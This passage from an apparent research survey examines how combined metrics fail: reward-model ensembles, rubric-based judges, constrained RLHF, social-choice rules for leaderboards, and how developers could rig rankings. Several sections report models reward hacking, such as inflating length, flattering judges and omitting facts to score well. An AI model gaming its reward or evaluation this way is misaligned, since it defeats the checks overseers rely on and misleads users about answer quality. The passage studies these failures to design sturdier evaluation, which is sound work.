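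Dai and Xiao consider a similar objection, that diversity among metrics, rather than inconsistency, helps represent different values. They reply that diverse metrics will almost always be inconsistent in practice. That is probably right, but it makes inconsistency a side effect of diversity and gives no reason to expect inconsistency itself to protect against gaming. *Embracing Contradiction* is a position paper without experiments, so the claim about gaming remains largely untested.

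### Cheap gains in a composite

Every metric in a weighted sum is another way to raise the total, and an optimiser will tend to use whichever is easiest. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a deliberately poor composite of three metrics, none of which measured whether the answer was right. After standardising each feature, the composite rewarded citations with a weight of 1.0, legal jargon with 0.7 and length with 0.3.

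Length had the smallest weight but changed the most relative to its spread. The average answer grew from 107 to 193 words, and most answers hit the 256-token limit. The prompt asked for the final yes or no at the end, so the limit often cut it off. The share of properly formatted answers fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy, counting missing answers as wrong, fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The model may also have learned to avoid committing itself, and Sahoo and Shenk can't separate this from the effect of the limit. They didn't train on each feature alone, so we don't know whether the composite did more damage than a single feature would have. The experiment does show that a metric can do harm even when its weight is small, and that three metrics don't protect against a fault none of them measures.

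### Ensembles of reward models

The most direct tests of the independence argument use ensembles, which are groups of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and compared three rules for combining their scores:

- Mean: average the five scores.
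- Worst case: use the lowest score.
- Variance-penalised: take the mean and subtract λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the five models give one answer a score of 2 each, and give another answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. The mean rule ranks the second answer higher, by 2.6 to 2. The worst-case rule ranks the first higher, by 2 to 1. The variance-penalised rule with λ = 0.5 also ranks the first higher, by 2 to −2.52, because the second answer's scores have a variance of 10.24.

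Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, as in the earlier overoptimisation experiments. They tested best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates. All three rules improved the final score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters, the improvement reached about 75%. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation in either setting, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

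Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, and combining them with a small penalty on KL divergence prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They suspected that reward models with the same pretraining would share errors, so they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

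Scores from such models may not be directly comparable, which makes them hard to combine. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to that prompt wouldn't change its predictions. If each model's scores are offset by a different amount, the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the scores centred near zero.

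They then compared ensembles of five models on summarising online posts. The figures show how often an evaluator, which was itself a larger reward model, preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

These ensembles averaged their models' scores, which usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them. Varying the pretraining helped more than varying only the fine-tuning, as the independence argument predicts. But the gains were modest, and reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five models shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers came out as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries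 trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors easier to avoid.

The worst-case rule can't catch this, because even the lowest score is too high. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models' scores differ usefully on borderline cases but extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are very unlike the training data. This may also explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. Models with different seeds may fit random label errors differently, but every model will learn a consistent human preference for longer answers.

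Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a reward model on unfamiliar answers. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that was implausible at that point, judging by the reward model's training data. The reward model's choice matched a stronger model's in 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers but only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

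Instead of adding metrics, Dai and colleagues give the lowest possible value to any unsupported token, which steers the language model back to answers that the reward model can evaluate. They report that this controls overoptimisation better than the methods they compared it with. However, it can't correct the reward model's errors on familiar kinds of answer, such as those caused by a bias towards length in the preference data.

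Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into a single model. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that sharing a network has a drawback, because the members probably make more of the same errors.

### Rubrics with many criteria

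A newer approach gives each prompt its own rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met or not. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ.

One judge usually marks all the criteria in a rubric, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, even though the criteria look like many separate metrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the typical exploits. A judge swayed by self-praise could well mark several criteria too generously at once.

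In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model trained against a rubric exploits the judge that scores it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, marked the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

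| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected most of what the model had newly "learned". Testing the judge before training would have made it look much safer, because it wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced the same pattern of exploitation.

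The strong judge made only about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of all cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not its dose when the rubric asked for both. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The similarity suggests that the two judges' errors are far from independent, though a second judge may still catch some of them, because two judges can make the same kinds of error on different answers.

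A better judge also can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who rated the answers without one preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because most criteria check whether an answer contains something, which encourages long answers with many claims, but their evidence is only correlational. If they are right, adding ten more criteria of the same type would do little good, whereas adding one that penalised false statements might help a lot.

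### Stopping each metric before it misleads

A developer can also limit how far training pushes each metric. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied this with GPT-2, an early language model, which was rewarded on two metrics for writing the next line of a conversation. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches a person's reply, allowing for synonyms. The intent score measures how often the model's reply has the same purpose as the person's, such as asking a question.

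Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other metrics to represent quality, three for similarity to the person's reply and three for variety. They chose these six because the scores rose and then fell as training raised either target metric, rather than because the scores matched human preferences. They call the value of a target metric at which quality peaks that metric's proxy point.

The researchers first found each proxy point, the metric value at which quality peaked, by training on one metric alone. But METEOR and the intent score are correlated, so training on one also moved the other, and the peak for METEOR depended on the intent score. They therefore fitted a surface that predicted quality from both metrics together. Its peak differed from the two separate peaks, and thresholds taken from it worked better in training. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR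 and 0.48 for the intent score.

Their most successful method keeps the language model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each metric to equal its threshold. It gives each metric i a weight μᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and keeps adjusting it during training:

new μᵢ = old μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ),

where θᵢ is the threshold, vᵢ is the metric's current value and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the intent score is 0.44, it is 0.04 below its threshold, so its weight rises. At 0.50 its weight falls. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the score back down.

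This method beat training with fixed weights tuned over ten runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that treated the thresholds only as floors did almost as well, although the intent score rose past its proxy point. A version that maximised both metrics under caps did worse, apparently because training became unstable. Setting the thresholds 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high let the metrics rise beyond the point where they were useful.

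These results come from one small model and two metrics. The method also needs the quality score to find the thresholds, which in practice would mean asking people to rate outputs during training. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation by searching for the thresholds within a single run, but that search still needs the ratings.

### What constrained training guarantees

Adjusting the weights can itself make a metric oscillate around its floor. The weight grows while the metric is below the floor, and may still be large when the metric reaches it. The metric then overshoots, the weight shrinks, and the metric falls again.

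A simple game shows how this can get worse over time. One player changes x to raise the product xy, while the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0. If they start at (1, 0) and both take steps of 0.5 times the gradient, they move to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, −1). Their distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.12 to 1.25.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the usual guarantees for constrained training apply only to an average over the training steps, whereas developers release the final model, which may still be oscillating. Their method corrects each update using a prediction of how the model and the constraint weights are about to change. They prove that the final model converges to the best solution in an idealised setting where training can choose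 any probabilities for the possible answers. For a real neural network, they prove only that it ends up near the best solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

The proof assumes that some model exceeds every floor by a margin, so it doesn't apply when developers set floors that no model can meet all at once. The floors also apply to average scores from learned reward models, so a model could meet a safety floor and still give some very unsafe answers, or meet it by exploiting errors in the safety reward model. And a floor under one metric doesn't stop training from overoptimising another.

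### When another metric helps

A new metric helps most when it makes different errors from the existing ones. Developers need to check this on outputs that training or selection has pushed towards high scores, because metrics that look equally accurate on ordinary outputs can behave very differently there. They could take the outputs that the current metric rates highest, ask people which ones it overrates, and see whether the new metric overrates the same ones. A different type of metric, such as a factual check alongside a preference model, is more likely to pass this test than a retrained copy of the current one.

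The new metric also needs a floor, or the old one needs a cap, so that a large gain on one can't offset a serious loss on the other. The limit has to take effect before the damage starts. Sahoo and Shenk capped the reward for length at about 308 words, but that is more than fits into the 256 tokens available, so the model filled the space without reaching the cap.

At least one metric should never be a target, and it should come from a different source than the targets. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their models once with a reward model trained on the same preference data and once with a general language model that had not seen that data. The general model detected more overoptimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, in which a stronger judge from another model family marks the answers every 20 training steps. The paper also tracks the training reward, because a countermeasure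 can appear to reduce gaming merely by slowing training.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible check that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the trained model's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely the model would have been to write them without the rubric. A smaller gap means the model already follows the rubric more closely without being shown it. In all four main training runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. But the gap depends on the rubric, so it probably can't detect what the rubric leaves out. Developers who use the gap to decide when to stop are also selecting on it, so they need a different metric to evaluate the final model.

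## How can disagreeing metrics be combined into one ranking?

A buyer can choose a system from a Pareto front, but a leaderboard has to list every model in a single order. Since the eighteenth century, social choice theory has dealt with the similar problem of combining many voters' rankings of candidates into one group ranking. For AI benchmarks, the models are the candidates, and the ranking of models on each metric or task is one voter's ballot.

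### Majority votes that form a cycle

An obvious rule is to compare the models two at a time and put A above B if A wins on more metrics. This doesn't always produce a ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a counterexample in results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The results come from Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which records each model's response time and answer length as well as its accuracy. On formal logic, three models scored as follows:

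| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model a leaderboard puts first, another model beats it on two of the three metrics. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

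Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this figure makes cycles look more common than they are. They checked every set of three metrics from a list of six, and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle on any set. With more than 20 models, each subject has roughly 30,000 combinations of three models and three metrics that could produce a cycle. Even with random rankings, only about one combination in 18 would.

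A second experiment, which combined 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of metrics, gives a better idea of how often cycles occur. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, but many of the metric sets consisted largely of near-identical versions of accuracy, which makes agreement easy. With one version of accuracy plus time and length, the figure was 81%. Cycles become more common as the number of models grows: across all sets of three metrics, the share of consistent rankings fell from 98% with three models to 80% with nine. Someone comparing a handful of models will therefore rarely encounter a cycle, but the publisher of a leaderboard with dozens of models probably will.

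The formal logic example also shows that majority voting ignores the size of the differences between models. The correct answers are single letters, so the models' average lengths differ by at most one byte, yet length counts for as much as GPT-4's 16-point lead in accuracy.

### Adding a model can reorder the others

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives a model one point on each metric for every other model it beats, then ranks the models by their total points. The ranking can't contain a cycle, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included.

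Suppose a model earns one point on each metric for every model it beats. Three metrics rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If only A and B are compared, A wins by 3 points to 2. If C is added, A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2, so B wins. The winner changes even though A and B keep their order on every metric and nobody has a reason to choose C, which is worse than B on all five. This happens because C ranks between B and A on two metrics, so B earns two points on each of them instead of one.

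Adding a model to a ranking can change the order of the real models already in it. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on high school world history and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on time without moving GPT-3.5. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model made at least one pair of the original 15 swap places.

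Mean win rate, a popular rule for leaderboards, has the same weakness because it always gives the same ranking as the Borda count. It averages the share of rivals that a model beats on each metric, which is the same as dividing each model's Borda points by a fixed number. If there are no ties, ranking by average place also gives this order, since a model in place r out of m beats m − r rivals.

### Arrow's theorem

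Someone might hope to find a cleverer rule with neither fault. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible for rules that use only rankings. With at least three models and two metrics, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any combination of rankings | Majority voting, used only where no cycles can arise |
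| Social ordering | The result is a consistent ranking, possibly with ties | Majority voting in general |
| Weak Pareto | If A beats B on every metric, A ranks above B | Listing the models alphabetically |
| Non-dictatorship | No single metric decides every comparison | Ranking by accuracy alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two | The Borda count and mean win rate |

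A short argument shows why the conditions clash, at least for rules that treat all metrics alike and all models alike. Suppose there are three metrics. Independence means that the order of two models can depend only on how many metrics favour each, so the rule must handle every 2–1 split in the same way. It has three options:

- The model that wins on two metrics ranks higher. The formal logic results then form a cycle.
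- The model that wins on one metric ranks higher. The same results form a cycle in the opposite direction.
- The two models tie. Suppose two metrics rank the models A, B, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. A then ties with C, and C ties with B, so a consistent ranking must also tie A with B. But A beats B on all three metrics, so weak Pareto requires A to rank higher.

Arrow's full proof also covers rules that give some metrics more influence than others.

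The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use the scores themselves. Comparing A and B by mean score uses only their own scores, so adding C can't change their order. In the formal logic example, a developer could subtract a penalty for time and length from each model's accuracy. If the length penalty is 1 percentage point per byte, GPT-4 stays ahead of Qwen1.5 unless the time penalty reaches about 10 points per tenth of a second. Any fixed penalty rates remove the cycle, because each model then has a single score.

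Averaging the metrics into one score requires someone to choose how much each metric counts. It also assumes that a one-point gain means the same on every metric, and Zhang and Hardt point out that a mean rewards progress on easy tasks more than progress on hard ones. A rule based only on rankings avoids these assumptions, but it can't distinguish a lead of 0.1 points from a lead of 30.

### Single-peaked rankings

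Another option is to give up universal domain, the requirement that a method handle every possible combination of rankings. Real metrics don't produce every combination, and some patterns of rankings guarantee that majority voting will produce a consistent overall ranking.

The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be put in a single order so that, for each metric, scores fall steadily on both sides of the best model. For example, the models might be ordered by size. Small models do best on speed, while accuracy might peak at a medium or large size.

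Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the MMLU subject of human ageing:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

From top to bottom, accuracy gets steadily worse, time gets steadily better, and length is best in the middle. A different model is best on each metric, but majority voting still ranks GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-1106-Preview consistently.

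With single-peaked rankings and an odd number of metrics, majority voting always works. If the metrics are sorted by where their best models stand in the line, the winner is the middle metric's best model. This model beats every model further down the line because it ranks higher on the middle metric and on every metric sorted above it, which together make a majority. The same argument applies in reverse to the models further up.

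With three models, it is enough to check whether at least one never comes last. If so, the rankings are single-peaked, because that model can be placed in the middle. GPT-4-0613 never comes last. In formal logic, each of the three models comes last on one metric, so no arrangement of them on a line makes the rankings single-peaked.

Gordienko and colleagues checked all 3,486 combinations of their model sets and metric sets. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Many of these combinations used only versions of accuracy as metrics, where the condition held in 411 of 415 cases. These versions differ only in how they treat extra text and formatting, so their agreement is unsurprising. When the metric set included time or length, the condition held in 1,015 of 3,071 cases (33%).

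The result also depends on how ties are broken. The 41% comes from breaking them alphabetically, which puts tied models in the same order on every metric and probably adds some artificial agreement. With random tie-breaking, the figure fell to 30%.

Majority voting often works even without this structure. Gordienko and colleagues also examined seven conventional machine learning methods on 80 datasets, using accuracy, training time and prediction time as the metrics. None of the datasets had single-peaked rankings, and only four met any of the study's three sufficient conditions. Even so, majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets. On another 21, some methods formed a cycle, but one method still beat every other.

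This matters because many users need a winner rather than a full ranking. If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the Smith set, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. A team can then choose from this shortlist by whatever it cares about most, such as accuracy. On 18 of the 19 remaining datasets, the shortlist excluded at least one method.

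A winner is also more reliable than a full ranking. When Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the resamples, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

Majority voting still requires a team to choose weights. Gordienko and colleagues note that a team can give a metric more weight by counting its ranking several times. A team can also do this by accident. If three of five metrics are versions of accuracy and they all agree, the other two, time and length, can't affect the result.

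### Why diverse tasks make rankings less stable

Benchmarks that cover many kinds of task give a fuller picture of a model, but their combined rankings tend to be more fragile. Zhang and Hardt measured this in 18 benchmarks, treating each task as a voter. Seven of the benchmarks, including MMLU and the language understanding benchmark SuperGLUE, average scores. The other eleven use mean win rate. They include three from HELM and seven from HEIM, HELM's counterpart for image generators.

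Their measure of diversity is 1 − W, where W is Kendall's measure of agreement between several rankings. For n tasks and m models,

W = 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

Each model's total is the sum of its places over all the tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. In the earlier Borda example with five metrics, the totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C. The average is 10, so S = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, W = 0.28 and the diversity is 0.72. Diversity is 0 when the rankings are identical and close to 1 when they are random.

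Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by searching for the change that would most disturb the overall ranking without changing the order of the models on any task. For mean win rate, they ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves, then searched for the group of lower-ranked models that would most disturb this ranking if added.

Adding models can't reorder a ranking based on mean scores, so for benchmarks that use one, the researchers simulated replacing some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task towards the guessing level by the same proportion, which shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order on that task. The search could choose a different share of answers to replace in each task.

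The table shows how closely diversity was correlated with two measures of the resulting disturbance:

| Rule | Share of model pairs that swap | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (7 benchmarks) | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Mean win rate (11 benchmarks) | 0.61 | 0.50 |

SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change swapped 12% of the pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks range from mathematics to commonsense reasoning, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change swapped 54%. A random reordering would swap about half of the pairs.

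For mean scores, the direction of this result is expected. Shrinking all the gaps on a task has the same effect as lowering its weight, and the search could leave 1% or less of a task's correct answers intact, which almost removes the task. As long as the weights are positive, they affect the order only when the tasks rank the models differently. Zhang and Hardt add a measure of how large the effect can be. Even when at least half of the correct answers in every task had to stay intact, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move by 45% of the greatest possible distance.

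These are worst cases, so ordinary changes will do less damage. The figures for mean win rate are also based on few models. Each HEIM benchmark covers 26, so the top fifth contains only about five, and a "largest move" of 0.5 means moving two places. Zhang and Hardt also had to estimate missing scores to calculate the diversity of some benchmarks, which may have weakened the correlations.

Stability isn't a good goal in itself. Zhang and Hardt note that a benchmark made of many copies of one task is perfectly stable but measures no more than that task. A publisher who wants broad coverage should probably accept some instability and show readers how much the ranking depends on the weights.

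### Mean scores and mean win rates in practice

Suppose Model P scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tasks, and Model Q scores 70, 64 and 64. P has the higher mean, at 70 against 66, but Q has the higher mean win rate because it beats P on two of the three tasks. The mean is better if a 20-point lead on one task is worth more than 4-point leads on two others. Mean win rate is better if the tasks are scored on such different scales that the sizes of the leads can't be compared.

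HELM's older general leaderboards, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, ranked models by mean win rate, but their March 2025 successor uses the mean score. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) explains that the rule changed because mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and because small changes in scores can affect it too much.

The second problem is worst when models have similar scores. Suppose ten models are within one point of each other on one of five tests. A model that gains a point on that test might go from last to first, which would raise its mean win rate by 20 percentage points but its mean score by only 0.2 points.

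The new leaderboard averages scores from five tests, after rescaling one of them from 1–10 to 0–1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's lead mainly to its high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics. Other models came first on the other four tests, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two of them.

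A mean can't make such a close result reliable. An extra 2.5 points on any one test would have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet level with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GPQA, which had 448 questions, that is about one standard deviation of a model's score. (HELM is no longer under active development. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, it entered maintenance mode in June 2026.)

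### Fitting one ability to all the scores

Both rules work best when every model has taken every test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead uses a common-factor model, the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each AI model an ability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is

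1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The method estimates the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 73% on it, but 27% on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 160. Because the method accounts for this difference in difficulty, it doesn't penalise a model for taking only the harder test, as a plain mean would. It can also compare two models that have no tests in common, as long as other models' results link the tests.

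This method assumes that one number describes a model well enough. If a benchmark ranks the models very differently from the rest, the best fit gives it a shallow slope, so it has little effect on any model's ability score. This is sensible if the disagreement is noise, but otherwise it hides real differences in what models are good at. The method also doesn't fully solve the problem of irrelevant alternatives. A new model's scores can change the estimated difficulties and slopes, which can in principle reorder two older models whose ability scores are close.

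### Do revisions to an index change the leader?

The Intelligence Index, the composite that OpenAI quoted in its launch announcement for Astra, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. The index is a weighted mean, so adding a model doesn't reorder the others, but changing the tests or weights can. The company revised the index several times in 2026:

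| Version | Date | Main change | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | More emphasis on tasks where models act as agents | Claude Fable 5 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | Newer models to grade the answers | Claude Opus 5 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Two tests added, one removed, and twice as much weight on private test sets | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 | September | One test replaced and another upgraded | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53 |

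The leader changed three times if the tie counts, mostly because of new models. Claude Fable 5 was already first when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Opus 5 "remains" first, with a score of 63. Fable 5.1 was probably already leading before version 4.2, since its score of 65.7 in OpenAI's announcement seems to come from version 4.1.1.

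Even the tie on version 4.3 may be a result of rounding. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 on the Pareto front for score and cost, although it costs $7.63 per task and Astra costs $3.26. Because Fable 5.1 costs more, it can be on the front only if its unrounded score is slightly higher than Astra's.

The revisions did change the order below first place. Astra was behind Opus 5 and Fable 5 in OpenAI's announcement, but on version 4.3 it scores 53, ahead of Opus 5 at 51 and Fable 5 at 50. A buyer who used the index to choose between Astra and Opus 5 would have got opposite answers within a few weeks. Some of the difference may come from how OpenAI and Artificial Analysis chose the settings for each model, but version 4.2 also changed a large part of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond because top models had nearly reached the maximum score, and raised the weight of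 private test sets from 20% to 40% to make gaming harder.

Only six points separate the top six models on version 4.3, so even a change of grader can matter. Most models' scores moved by less than a point on version 4.1.1, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

Version 4.3 of the index gives 10% of the weight to Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points on that test, which gives it a 0.7-point advantage on the index. Artificial Analysis's current methodology, version 5.0.1, adds a scientific version of the test and raises the weight of command-line work to 25%. If Astra led by 7.1 points on both tests, its advantage on the index would be 1.8 points.

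The problem of irrelevant alternatives can also return through a single component. The test with the joint largest weight in version 5.0.1, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, a number that depends on how often a model's work beats other models' work in direct comparisons. New entrants could therefore change the ratings of older models. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index and converts it to a score with

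(Elo − 500) / 2,000,

limited to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points becomes 5 points on this component and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. Freezing keeps new models from reordering old ones, but models that joined the index months apart may have earned their ratings against different opponents.

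## How easily can a developer raise one model to the top of a combined leaderboard?

The rules for combining metrics also differ in how easy they are to game. A developer who wants first place without building a generally better model can train on some of the leaderboard's tasks, or enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

### Training on a few tasks

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance to the first tactic by calculating, for each model, the smallest number of tasks whose test data the developer would have to include in training to put that model first. A higher number means more work and a greater risk of getting caught.

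If a leaderboard ranks models by mean score, a developer can easily calculate which tasks to train on to close a gap. Suppose the leaderboard averages ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and a model is 0.04 behind the leader. It needs 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 more points in total. If it scores 0.7 and 0.8 on two tasks, training on both could add at most 0.3 and 0.2 points, for a total of 0.5, which is enough. In general, the developer sorts the tasks by the model's room for improvement, largest first, and works down the list until the possible gains cover the gap.

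Under majority voting, a developer never needs to train a model on more than half of the tasks to bring it to the top, because a model that comes first on half of the tasks beats or ties with every rival on at least that half. Half of the tasks is also always enough when a leaderboard uses each model's median score, provided that training can raise the model's scores to the leader's median.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the number for each of 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, and for each of 22 models from HELM on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

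| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed by the median model | BIG-Bench Hard: models needing five or fewer | MMLU: subjects needed by the median model | MMLU: models needing five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 13 of 24 | 1.0% | 16 of 57 | 3 of 22 |
| Median score | 12 of 24 | 1.0% | 23 of 57 | 2 of 22 |
| Majority voting | 12 of 24 | 0.3% | 29 of 57 | 1 of 22 |
| Mean win rate | 22 of 24 | 0.5% | 44.5 of 57 | 1 of 22 |

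Mean win rate, which averages the share of rivals that a model beats on each task, is by far the hardest method to game for a typical model. But a typical model is far from first place, and the methods differ less for models near the top, whose developers are probably the most tempted to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could take first place under the mean by training on at most five tasks, compared with 22 under mean win rate and 15 under majority voting. These counts include the current leader, which needs no training. On MMLU, only two other models could take first place under the mean by training on five subjects, and none could under mean win rate or majority voting. The MMLU figures are rough because they are based on so few models.

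An invented example shows why a developer must train on more tasks to top a leaderboard that uses mean win rate than one that averages scores. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on each of 24 tasks and the leader scores 0.75 on each. A perfect score on one task puts the model 0.25 ahead there, which offsets one task where it is still 0.25 behind, so perfect scores on 12 tasks close the gap. Now suppose the leaderboard uses mean win rate, and on each task the model beats half of its rivals while the leader beats 95%. First place on a task puts the model only 0.05 ahead, and it is still 0.45 behind on each of the others, so it needs first place on 22 tasks to overtake the leader.

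The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that training on a task produces a perfect score. If training raised each score only to 0.8, and that was still enough for first place on the task, mean win rate would lose almost all of its advantage, because the developer would need 20 tasks under the mean and 22, as before, under mean win rate.

Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer. They assume that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and never lowers the model's scores on other tasks, and that the competing models don't change. However, they also assume that training on one task never improves another, which works against the developer. Training on MMLU's college mathematics questions might well help with its high school ones. A developer could raise many scores at once by training on material that resembles the whole benchmark,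 without using any test questions, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of how hard that would be.

Mean win rate is also unstable, so a developer may be able to change the order of existing models by entering another one.

### What NP-hardness protects against

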